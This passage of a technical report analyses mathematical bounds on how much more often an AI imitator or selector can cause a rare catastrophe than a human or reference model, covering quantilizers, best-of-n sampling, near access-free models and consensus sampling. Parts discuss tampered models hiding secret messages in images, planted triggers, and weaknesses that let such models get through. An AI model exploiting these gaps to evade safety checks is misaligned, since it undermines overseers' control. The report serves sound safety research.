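A single outcome with a large ratio violates the cap, however unlikely that outcome is. Suppose the imitator copies the human except for one action, which the imitator takes with probability 10⁻¹⁵ and the human takes with probability 10⁻²⁰. The KL divergence is about 10⁻¹⁴ nats, and the chance that the imitator takes the action even once in a billion uses is one in a million. But the likelihood ratio for that action is 100,000, so the max-divergence is about 11.5 nats. If the human had zero probability of taking the action, the max-divergence would be infinite.

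Ordinary small errors also raise the max-divergence more than they raise divergences of finite order. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) considers a distribution whose likelihood ratios all differ slightly from 1. Shrinking these differences by a common factor reduces the divergence at any finite order by the square of that factor, but reduces the max-divergence only in proportion to it. For example, if half of the human's behaviour is 14% more likely under the imitator and the other half 14% less likely, the KL divergence is 0.01 nats and the max-divergence is 0.13. Making the errors ten times smaller reduces the KL divergence to 0.0001 nats but the max-divergence only to 0.014.

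The caps on each step of a long task multiply, as the previous section showed. In *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) call the corresponding rule for privacy "basic composition". Under this rule, each step must stay within about 0.07% of the human to keep a thousand-step task within a factor of 2.

Testing cannot confirm a cap either. The same problem arises with the cap in standard differential privacy. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate this cap from samples. It also cites an earlier result that no test with a finite number of queries can verify differential privacy.

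The action with probability 10⁻¹⁵ shows why. A million samples from that imitator would include the action with a probability of only one in a billion, so they would almost certainly look like samples from a perfect copy of the human. A larger sample could reveal rarer actions, but would probably still miss any that are rare enough. Averaging the log ratio over samples doesn't help, because this action contributes only about 10⁻¹⁴ nats even to the true average.

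Even when developers can compute both probabilities for any given output, as when the reference is another language model, they can't check every output. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different replies of twenty tokens. A cap on whole courses of action therefore usually has to come from how the system chooses its actions. Quantilizers provide such a cap by sampling from the best-scoring fraction of a reference distribution. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes other methods that provide one, designed for near access-freeness.

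### Allowing a small excess

The weaker privacy guarantee from the previous section tolerates a few large ratios:

p ≤ γ·q + δ, for some γ of at least 1.

For a given γ, the smallest δ that works for every event is the largest excess of P(A) over γ·Q(A). This is the hockey-stick divergence,

E_γ(P‖Q) = max over A of [P(A) − γ·Q(A)] = Σ max(0, P(x) − γ·Q(x)).

The event with the largest excess contains exactly the outcomes whose likelihood ratio is above γ, since these add to the excess and outcomes with a lower ratio would reduce it. The divergence is an f-divergence, Σ Q·f(P/Q), with f(t) = max(0, t − γ). The graph of f is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line, like a hockey stick. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, treat the divergence as a generalisation of total variation, which is the case γ = 1. Sarwate and colleagues explain that with γ = e^ε, it is the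 δ of approximate differential privacy.

Raising γ lowers δ. If the max-divergence is finite, δ first reaches zero when ln γ equals the max-divergence. *Non-Linear Strong Data-Processing for Quantum Hockey-Stick Divergences* (2025) uses this fact in the quantum version of the theory. For the biased steering system, δ never reaches zero, but it quickly becomes negligible. We can calculate it from a formula for normal distributions in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020). The last column gives an upper bound on the probability of a correction above 6, for which q = 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

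| γ | δ | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2.3 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

At γ = 2.3 the limit equals the true value of p, because the corrections above 6 are exactly those with a likelihood ratio above about 2.3, which makes A the event with the largest excess. More generally, if we know δ for every γ, the smallest value of γ·q + δ over all γ is the highest probability the imitator could give to any event of probability q.

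We can also fix δ and find the smallest γ. The logarithm of that γ is the smooth max-divergence, which *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) relates to the hockey-stick divergence by a duality. In the steering example, the max-divergence is infinite, but the smooth max-divergence at δ = 10⁻¹⁶ is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats.

The weaker guarantee holds if the imitator produces outcomes with ratios above γ with total probability at most δ. The other outcomes in A then contribute at most γ·q to p, and the high-ratio ones contribute at most δ. Vyas and colleagues use this reasoning to derive an event bound from KL divergence, but they have to assume that the log ratio stays close to its average except with probability δ, which a small KL divergence alone doesn't imply. Limiting the total probability of high-ratio outcomes to δ is also stricter than necessary,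 as Sarwate and colleagues note, because the hockey-stick divergence counts only the excess above γ·Q(x).

### The excess as an additive floor

For any fixed γ, the bound cannot fall below δ, just as a total variation bound cannot fall below the total variation distance. Sarwate and colleagues mention an example from privacy, in which a system holds the records of n people and publishes one of them, chosen at random, in full. Replacing one person's record changes the output with probability 1/n, so the system satisfies the guarantee with γ = 1 and δ = 1/n. With a million people, δ is one in a million, yet someone's privacy is violated every time. Privacy researchers therefore usually choose a δ far below 1/n.

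For an imitator, δ has to be small compared with the human's probability of the catastrophe. In the running example, γ = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ would allow 2.1 expected catastrophes, of which only 0.1 comes from δ.

Unlike a cap, δ can be estimated from samples.

*Minimax Rates of Estimating Approximate Differential Privacy* (2019) develops an estimator that needs only the outputs of the two systems. For a fixed set of possible outputs, its error shrinks at the usual statistical rate with more samples, and no estimator has a faster rate. The estimator is of limited help for very rare events. If an imitator has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing something the human never does, δ is at least 10⁻⁹ at every γ, and detecting that would take billions of samples.

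### The excess that KL and Rényi bounds allow

A bound on another divergence also limits δ. For KL, Sason and Verdú find the smallest constant c_γ for which

max(0, t − γ) ≤ c_γ · (t ln t − t + 1)

at every likelihood ratio t. We then replace t by P(x)/Q(x), multiply by Q(x) and sum over all outcomes. The left-hand side becomes the hockey-stick divergence. The right-hand side becomes c_γ·K, where K is the KL divergence from imitator to human, because the terms −t + 1 add up to zero. Hence, for γ above 1,

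p ≤ γ·q + c_γ·K.

The constant is 1/ln s, where s is the number greater than γ that satisfies γ ln s = s − 1. Sason and Verdú prove that no smaller constant works for every pair of distributions.

*The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* uses the same method for Rényi divergence, with t^α on the right-hand side. At order 10, the resulting δ is about 26 times smaller than the one from the conversion privacy researchers used before. However, it doesn't go to zero as the divergence does, for the same reason that the Hölder bound doesn't shrink to q. Replacing t^α with t^α − 1 − α(t − 1) fixes this, because the sum over outcomes becomes e^((α−1)D_α) − 1, which goes to zero with the divergence. The table gives the corrected limits on δ for a budget of 0.01 nats.

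| γ | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0080 | 0.0025 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 0.0028 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |

Under the KL bound, raising γ from 2 to 1,000 lowers δ by a factor of only seven, because c_γ shrinks like 1/ln γ. Under a bound on the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, δ shrinks faster, like γ^(−(α−1)).

For any fixed γ, these values are floors. But γ is a parameter of the analysis, so we can choose a larger one for a rarer event. In the running example, the best γ under the KL bound is about 58,000, which limits p to 0.00079. At order 10, the best γ is about 5.6, which limits p to 6.3 × 10⁻⁹. Both results agree with the exact limits in the earlier sections.

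When developers have Rényi bounds at several orders, they can compute the resulting bound for each order separately and use the strongest one at each point. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* that no other method gives a stronger bound from Rényi guarantees alone.

### The growth rule

All these results follow from how fast the function f in Σ Q(x)·f(P(x)/Q(x)) grows when the likelihood ratio is large. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, so we can choose a version of f that is never negative. Dropping the term for "A does not happen" from the two-outcome inequality then leaves

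q · f(p/q) ≤ D.

If t = p/q, the left-hand side equals p · f(t)/t, so f(t)/t is the divergence per unit of probability that the imitator assigns to A. As A becomes rarer, q shrinks and t grows for a fixed p, so the bound on p depends on how f(t)/t behaves as t grows.

| Divergence | f(t) | f(t)/t for large t | Limit on p for very small q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | max(0, t − 1) | 1 | TV |
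| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)²/2 | 1/2 | 2H² |
| KL from human to imitator | t − 1 − ln t | 1 | J |
| KL from imitator to human | t ln t − t + 1 | ln t − 1 | K/(ln(p/q) − 1) |
| Rényi, order α | t^α − 1 − α(t − 1) | t^(α−1) | proportional to q^((α−1)/α) |
| Cap of c on the ratio | 0 up to c, infinite above | infinite above c | c·q |

(Rényi divergence is the logarithm of such a sum, rescaled, rather than the sum itself.)

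When f grows linearly, f(t)/t approaches a constant, so the divergence can stay finite even if the imitator gives some probability to A and the human never causes it. This produces the additive floor. Sason and Verdú define the divergence in such cases through the limit of f(t)/t, and *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) adopts the same convention. When f grows like t ln t, the divergence per unit of probability the imitator gives to A grows without limit, but only logarithmically in p/q. When f grows like t^α, it grows as a power of p/q, and the upper bound on p falls as a power of q.

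Hockey-stick divergences give another way to see this ordering. Sason and Verdú show that many divergences are weighted sums of hockey-stick divergences over all γ from 1 upwards, taken in both directions. In the direction that measures the imitator's excess over the human, KL weights the excess above γ by 1/γ, so very large ratios get little weight. Chi-squared weights every γ equally, and orders above 2 give more weight to larger γ. Total variation uses only γ = 1, so an excess at a ratio of 2 counts the same as an equal excess at a ratio of a billion.

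The inequality q · f(p/q) ≤ D limits the ratio p/q to at most the value of t at which f(t) reaches D/q, and D/q grows without limit as q shrinks. If f is very steep, this maximum ratio grows slowly, so the bound can come close to proportionality without a hard cap. For example, with f(t) = e^(t−1) − t and D = 0.01, the maximum ratio is about 17 when q is 10⁻⁹ and about 24 when q is 10⁻¹². The ratio stays below a fixed number for every q only if f becomes infinite at a finite ratio, which means that the bound contains a cap.

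## Sampling methods that cap the likelihood ratio

Developers can build a cap on the likelihood ratio into the way a system chooses its actions. Suppose a reference model B, such as an existing imitator of the human, gives the catastrophic event A a probability of b. The system draws n independent candidates from B and outputs one of them. It can cause A only if at least one of the candidates does, and the chance of that is at most n·b, so

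p ≤ n·b.

The same argument works for every event, so no outcome is more than n times as likely under the system as under B. This cap holds however the system picks, even with a malicious selector that takes a catastrophic candidate whenever one appears.

The methods below all rely on this kind of selection. They differ in how they select and in where the reference comes from, and the choice of reference matters more.

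### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. The score usually reflects what people want imperfectly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

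A quantilizer ranks actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until their total probability under the reference is f. It then samples from these in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each action it keeps becomes 1/f times as likely as under the reference, except that an action at the threshold may get less probability than that, and every other action gets probability zero. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/f. With f = 1 the quantilizer copies the reference, and as f approaches zero it picks the best-scoring action that the reference might take.

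For example, if the reference is the human clerk from the first section and the score measures how quickly files leave the desk, deleting ranks first, followed by forwarding, answering and querying. With f = ½, the quantilizer deletes 12% of files, forwards 8% to a stranger and answers the other 80%, so the probability of A doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. With f = 0.1, it only deletes or forwards, so it always causes A. When the score favours the catastrophe, the only protection is that the reference rarely causes it. If b is 10⁻⁹ and f is 0.01, p is at most 10⁻⁷, which means at most 100 expected catastrophes in a billion uses.

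This last quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its reference. If we knew only that figure, we could not rule out a p of 25%.

No system with the same cap has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. An action's probability cannot exceed 1/f times its reference probability. A quantilizer gives the top-scoring action that maximum, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which makes the expected score as high as the cap allows. The previous section showed that only a cap keeps every kind of harm within a fixed factor of its level under the reference, so quantilizing also gives the highest expected score possible with that guarantee.

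### When quantilizing helps

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the true value of an action into the part that the score measures and a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and the human's actions lose an average of $1 in hidden value. The expected-harm inequality then limits the average hidden loss of a quantilizer with f = 0.1 to $10. The quantilizer therefore has a better guarantee than plain imitation only if selection raises the average score by more than $9.

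The cap protects less well if actions can have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of the human's actions have a hidden benefit of $1 million and the other half a hidden cost of $1 million, for an average of zero. If the score happens to favour the harmful half, a quantilizer with f = ½ loses $1 million per action. This is within the cap, because it only doubles the human's average harm of $500,000 per action before counting benefits, but the quantilizer has also lost the benefits that offset that harm. Carey proves that when hidden value has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden costs are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain optimisation.

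Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The optimisers exploited the flaw in all three and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only one where the theory gave them a guarantee.

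These quantilizers were neural networks trained by behaviour cloning on the highest-scoring demonstrations. Such a network only approximates a quantilizer, and its training objective controls the KL divergence in the direction that leaves an additive floor. Training a network on selected outputs takes less compute than selecting afresh each time, but it removes the cap on the likelihood ratio.

### Repeated choices and output bits

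MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes two decisions separately with f = ⅛, the likelihood ratio for the pair can reach 64, but quantilizing the pair as one decision caps it at 8. Even with f = 0.99, a thousand separate steps allow a ratio of about 23,000. A system therefore has to rank whole plans to keep the cap low.

Because ranking every possible plan is impractical, the system can draw N plans from the reference, score them and choose at random among the best f·N. The sample contains N·b catastrophic plans on average, and the system selects each with probability at most 1/(f·N), so p is still at most b/f. However, the system must generate and score N plans for each one it uses.

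One objection is that a quantilizer is little more than an optimiser with a very short output. If a fixed pseudo-random list of plans follows the reference's probabilities, roughly the first 1/f entries probably include one from the best fraction f. An optimiser needs only about log₂(1/f) bits to point to it, or about 7 bits for f = 0.01. Conversely, if the reference favours plans with short descriptions, a quantilizer with a small enough f performs at least as well as the best plan that fits in a given number of bits. By this argument, if even a few bits from a dangerous optimiser are unsafe, a quantilizer is unsafe too.

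The cap can reasonably be read as a number of bits. Each bit of choice can at most double the probability of A, so 7 bits cannot raise a one-in-a-billion event above about one in eight million. But the event's starting probability depends on the reference distribution. A reference that favours short descriptions may give a dangerous plan a probability of one in a million just because 20 bits are enough to state it, whereas a careful human may have almost no probability of choosing the same plan.

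### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models often generate n replies and return the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. This is the sampled quantilizer with f·N = 1, and it caps the likelihood ratio at n.

If no two replies have the same score, we can write the ratio exactly. Let u be the fraction of the reference's replies that score below a given reply. Best-of-n makes that reply n·u^(n−1) times as likely, which is n for the very best replies and almost zero for poor ones. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected replies gives

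KL(system‖reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and ties can only lower it. The next table assumes that the reference gives A a probability of 10⁻⁹ and that people use the system a billion times.

| n | ln n | KL to reference (nats) | Expected catastrophes allowed by the cap | Allowed by the KL figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 2 | 13 million |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 10 | 81 million |
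| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 100 | 200 million |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 320 million |

For large n, the KL divergence is only about 1 nat below ln n, the limit on the max-divergence. A developer who reports only that a best-of-100 system is 3.6 nats from its reference has left out that the system can make a catastrophe at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference. The KL divergence alone would allow a much larger increase if the catastrophe is rare enough.

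Best-of-n is slightly less efficient than an exact quantilizer. At a cap of 100, the quantilizer's average output scores higher than 99.5% of the reference's replies, compared with 99.0% for best-of-n.

Picking the best of n continuations for each block of tokens, rather than once for the whole response, weakens the cap on the likelihood ratio. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL divergence of this blockwise variant is at most the bound for a single choice times the average number of blocks. The cap on the likelihood ratio grows faster, because the cap for a single choice is raised to the power of the number of blocks. With two candidates per block and ten blocks, the KL divergence is at most 1.9 nats, but the likelihood ratio can reach 1,024.

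### Near access-freeness

A quantilizer or a best-of-n system inherits the errors of its single reference. Using two references can remove errors that only one of them makes. Vyas and colleagues developed this approach to stop generative models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They call a model k-near access-free on a prompt if, for every such work, its divergence from a "safe" model trained without that work is at most k bits. The safe model corresponds to the human, since it could produce the work only by coincidence, and copying the work corresponds to the catastrophe.

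Their Lemma 2.2 is the multiplicative guarantee in bits. If the divergence is the max-divergence and S is the safe model, then for every event E,

P(E) ≤ 2^k · S(E).

Lemma 2.3 is the KL version mentioned in the previous section. If the log ratio stays within a fraction η of its average except with probability δ, then

P(E) ≤ 2^((1+η)k) · S(E) + δ.

To build a model with a cap, Vyas and colleagues split the data so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and train a model on each. For any work, at least one of the two models, M₁ and M₂, has never seen it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, divided by a constant Z so that the results add up to one:

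P(x) = min(M₁(x), M₂(x)) / Z, where Z = 1 − TV(M₁, M₂).

The numerator is never larger than either model's probability, so the ratio to each model is at most 1/Z. For the catastrophic event,

p ≤ min(M₁(A), M₂(A)) / (1 − TV(M₁, M₂)).

The total variation distance in this bound is between the two reference models, and it enters through a multiplying factor instead of an added term. Suppose each model outputs its own memorised work half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Their total variation distance is ½, so the cap is 2, and the combined model never outputs either work. Replacing the minimum with the geometric mean, √(M₁(x)·M₂(x)), gives a weaker guarantee that limits KL divergence to −2 log₂(1 − H²) bits.

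Sampling directly from the combined model can be hard, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version that filters the output of any existing model. It keeps a draw only if the existing model's probability of producing it is at most 2^k times its probability under every safe model. If the filter keeps a fraction ν of draws, the filtered model's probability of any output is at most 2^k/ν times that output's probability under every safe model. Lowering k makes the filter stricter but discards more draws, which takes more computation and moves the system further from the original model.

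In a test with small images, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to the training data. With k = 500, the filter rejected 3.5% of draws, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture. The formal cap on the likelihood ratio was about 2⁵⁰¹, or 10¹⁵¹. They argue that even a cap this large may be meaningful, because a safe model's chance of reproducing one particular image exactly could be around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the safe model, the cap gives no useful bound, because the product of the two is far above 1.

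They also combined two 350-million-parameter language models token by token. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than either original, and the cap averaged 0.228 bits per token, or a factor of 1.17. Over a hundred tokens, that average compounds to a factor of about seven million.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026) proves that these models can reproduce training data word for word. One reason is that the combined model always has to output something, even when its two components barely agree.

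Suppose a prompt describes the ideas in a book without quoting it. One model has memorised the book and always outputs it. The other was not trained on the book and gives it a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is zero for everything except the book, so rescaling raises the book's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 1. The cap on the likelihood ratio still holds, but it is 10³⁰ for this prompt. Cohen constructs a training algorithm that makes the combined model copy, in this way, any work whose ideas are unique in the data.

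A fixed cap for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because users can ask more than once. For any k above zero, Cohen constructs models that stay within k bits of random coin flips on every prompt but reveal their entire training data to a user who asks enough questions. An imitator has the same weakness if its cap applies to each reply separately and a catastrophe can take many replies. Cohen's definition of protection covers the user's whole interaction with the model. Differentially private training satisfies this definition if no copyrighted work influences more than one item in the training data, although the permitted risk grows with the number of works.

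### Consensus sampling

A system that can decline to answer doesn't have to rescale a tiny overlap. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use this to combine m models of which at least s are safe, without knowing which. They are concerned with harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as secret messages hidden in images. The algorithm has four steps:

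1. Pick one of the m models at random and draw an output x from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the m models gives to x.
3. Accept x with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all m.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

The table shows one round with three models and s = 2. Models 1 and 2 imitate a careful clerk, and someone has tampered with model 3.

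| | Answer | Query | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.599 | 0.400 | 0.001 |
| Model 2 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.003 |
| Model 3 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Average of all three | 0.400 | 0.299 | 0.301 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.002 |
| Chance of acceptance | 75% | 67% | 0.7% |

A randomly chosen model would produce A 30% of the time. The algorithm draws A just as often but rejects more than 99% of those draws, because two of the three models assign A a very low probability.

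To prove the general bound, note that a round draws x with a probability equal to the average of all m numbers. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so the round outputs x with probability g(x), the average of the s smallest. No choice of s models has a lower average than this. Summing over the outcomes in A, a round causes A with a probability no higher than the average risk of any s models, including the safest s. Since there are at most R rounds,

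p ≤ R · (average probability of A under the safest s models).

With R = 5 in the example, the limit is 5 × 0.002, or 1%. The actual value is 0.39%.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the unsafe models have no more influence than they would if they could only choose one of R draws from the safe models' average, or reject them all. That is a choice among R + 1 options, which carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

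### Abstention and overlap

A round produces an output with probability Z, the sum of g(x) over all outputs. With R rounds, the algorithm therefore abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the example, Z is 0.502, so it abstains 50% of the time with one round and 3% with five. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method with the same abstention rate has a smaller worst-case ratio.

Z depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability any safe model gives that output. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. In the worst case, where Z is exactly 0.1, the algorithm needs 44 rounds to bring its probability of abstaining below 1%. Choosing s = 1 gives a guarantee relative to the safest model, but any one model can then make the algorithm abstain.

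The main experiment used an open image model, Janus-Pro-7B, as both safe sources, and a third source that hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This confirms that the mechanism works in an easy case, where the two safe sources were the same distribution and so overlapped completely. Thirty trials also cannot rule out a failure rate of several per cent. In a separate simulation with random strings of bits, the algorithm suppressed long hidden messages more strongly than short ones, which safe sources often produce by chance.

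Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long outputs, because small differences in style accumulate. If Z is one in a million, answering 99% of the time takes about 4.6 million rounds, and the ratio can approach a million. Kalai and colleagues suggest using the method where answers are short or tightly specified, such as yes-or-no decisions. They also propose having large models give short hints to a small trusted model, which would write the output.

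Safe models must also fail independently. An attacker must plant the same hidden trigger in more than m − s models. But some prompts that defeat safety training work on many models, and consensus sampling offers little protection against them.

### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. It records each rejected candidate. If all R rounds fail, it takes up to s candidates with the highest chances of acceptance and returns the one with the largest total probability under the m − s models that assign it the highest probabilities. The paper reports better safety and usefulness than the original method at a similar speed.

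The change adds a term to the bound:

p ≤ R · (average probability of A under the safest s models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the fallback answer is catastrophic. For a fixed R this is an additive floor. In the three-model example with R = 5, all five rounds fail in 3% of uses. About 60% of the rejected candidates are catastrophic, and model 3's strong preference for them helps them win the final comparison. If we count repeated candidates separately, the fallback causes A about a third of the time. That raises p from 0.39% to 1.4%, above the 1% limit of the original algorithm.

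More rounds shrink the extra term quickly if the models overlap well. Bringing it below 10⁻¹⁰ takes 34 rounds at Z = ½ and about 2,300 at Z = 0.01.

### The gap between reference and human

Every cap in this section is relative to a reference distribution rather than to the human. For best-of-n, the reference is the language model that generates the candidates, and for consensus sampling, it is the average of the safest models. If the human causes A with probability 10⁻⁹ but the reference causes it with probability 10⁻³, a cap of 2 guarantees only that p is at most 0.002. This allows up to two million expected catastrophes in a billion uses, compared with one for the human.

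Ordinary training leaves room for a gap of this size. If the human never causes A and the KL divergence from human to reference is J, the earlier bound lets the reference cause A with probability up to 1 − e^(−J). If the scoring model prefers A to everything else, best-of-n raises this to

p = 1 − e^(−nJ).

With J = 0.01 and n = 100, the system causes A in 63% of uses while staying within its cap of 100.

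A system can avoid the gap by drawing its candidates from people. If ten people independently propose an action and the system picks one of the proposals, p is at most ten times the average person's probability of proposing A. This bound does not rely on a model of a human, but every decision requires work from ten people.

Combining models takes fewer resources, but it removes only the errors that the models don't share. Models trained on similar data may all give A the same excess probability, in which case taking the minimum doesn't reduce it. The minimum is guaranteed to remove the excess only if one of the models matches the human exactly. Bayesian imitation relies on the same assumption about its set of candidate models.

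## A Bayesian imitator that defers to the human when its models disagree

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its candidate models of the human, so it gives some probability to any action that a plausible candidate predicts. The imitator in the 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues instead takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible candidate assigns to it, and defers to the human with the remaining probability.

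Cohen and colleagues consider a system that has to learn while it works, over a single lifetime that never restarts. Most theory of imitation instead assumes that a task ends and starts afresh, as if a driving system got a new car after every crash. In their analysis, an event A is a set of possible lifetimes up to some step t, and q is the probability that the human would cause A within those t steps if the human acted throughout.

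### Choosing an action

The imitator starts with a finite or countable set of candidate models of the human and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the human acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The imitator's own actions carry no information about the human, so they leave the weights unchanged.

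The imitator then ranks the candidates by weight and forms a top set of those whose weight is at least β times the combined weight of themselves and every candidate ranked above them. (Cohen and colleagues call this threshold α, but this report uses α for the Rényi order.) With β = 0.001 and weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.0999 and 0.0001, the top set contains all but the fourth candidate. The set never contains more than 1/β candidates, because the nth candidate has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n.

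For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any top candidate gives it, and takes the action on its own with that probability. Unless the candidates agree exactly, these minimums add up to less than one. The shortfall, θ, is the probability that the imitator defers to the human, who then chooses the action.

The table shows one decision for the clerk, with three candidates in the top set. The first is exactly right about the human.

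| | Answer | Query | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (the true human) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Minimum (imitator acts alone) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Human acts after deferral (θ = 0.14) | 0.084 | 0.055 | 0.0014 |
| Total | 0.584 | 0.405 | 0.0114 |
| Total divided by the human's probability | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.14 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator with equal weights on the three candidates would delete 4% of files, four times the human's rate. The imitator that defers deletes 1.14%. On its own, it deletes no more often than the human would, because it uses the minimum probability across the candidates and the true human is one of them. Deferral then adds θ times the human's rate. So no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it is for the human. Deletion reaches that limit here because no candidate gives it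 a lower probability than the true human does.

### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the design on a simulated employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client, the employee says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The candidate set contains all 531,441 possible combinations of these twelve probabilities. A client leaves once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the set the client wants.

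With β = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator deferred to the human an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client left. Only three-eighths of the steps require a recommendation, so the human made about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations in each run. The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. Its top candidate models assigned probabilities between 11% and 44% to one recommendation for the second client, and the imitator made that recommendation on its own with the lowest of these probabilities, 11%.

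This shows that the method can save most of the human's work when the true human is among the candidates, but it gives little evidence about rare events. Even if each run had a 14% chance of losing a client, 20 runs would pass without a loss about 5% of the time.

### How often the imitator defers

Let w be the prior weight of the true human and k the number of available actions. Theorem 1 states that, averaged over possible lifetimes,

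Σ θ³ ≤ s, where s = k · β⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

and the sum runs over all steps, without end.

The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it defers. Cohen and colleagues first prove that, for a learner that sees every outcome, the sum of squared shortfalls is finite on average. The imitator sees the human's choice only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ to each term. The factor β⁻³ comes from bounding each top candidate's error using the error of their weighted average, which converges to the truth. A single candidate's error can be up to about 1/β times the average's, so its squared error gains a factor of β⁻², and summing over as many as 1/β candidates adds another factor of 1/β.

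The theorem allows the imitator to keep deferring forever, but less and less often. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes over all steps would be about 2.6, but the human would act about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

For the travel agency, if all candidates start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The human acted only 487 times, so the theorem's bound is very loose in this case. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the cubic dependence on β can be improved.

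### Keeping the true human in the top set

The limit of 1 + θ requires the true human to be in the top set. By Theorem 2, the probability that the true human ever leaves the set is at most β/w.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true human's weight, which starts at 1/w and never rises on average when the human acts. Because the reciprocal is also non-negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/β is at most β/w. As long as it stays below 1/β, the true human's weight is above β, which puts the true human in the top set because the weights sum to one.

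The correct candidate can drop out of the top set only if the human happens to make a run of choices that other candidates predicted better. This cannot happen if the human always acts the same way in the same situation, because the correct candidate then gives probability 1 to everything the human does. Its weight never falls below w, so it stays in the top set for any β up to w.

### From deferral to a limit on p

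Suppose for now that the true human stays in the top set. Each step multiplies the likelihood ratio of the lifetime so far by at most 1 + θ, so after t steps the ratio is at most the product of these factors. If the θs were certain to add up to no more than 0.1, every event would be at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely under the imitator as under the human.

But Theorem 1 limits deferral only on average, and the lifetimes that end in catastrophe may be exactly those with an unusual amount of it. The proof of Theorem 5 deals with this in three steps:

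1. If the imitator causes A with probability p, the average of Σθ³ within those lifetimes is at most s/p. A higher value would push the overall average above s.
2. For a given sum of cubes, the θs have the largest total when they are equal. Within A, the average total over t steps is therefore at most t^(2/3) · (s/p)^(1/3).
3. Since the ratio is at most the product of the factors 1 + θ, Jensen's inequality gives p ≤ q · exp(t^(2/3) · (s/p)^(1/3)).

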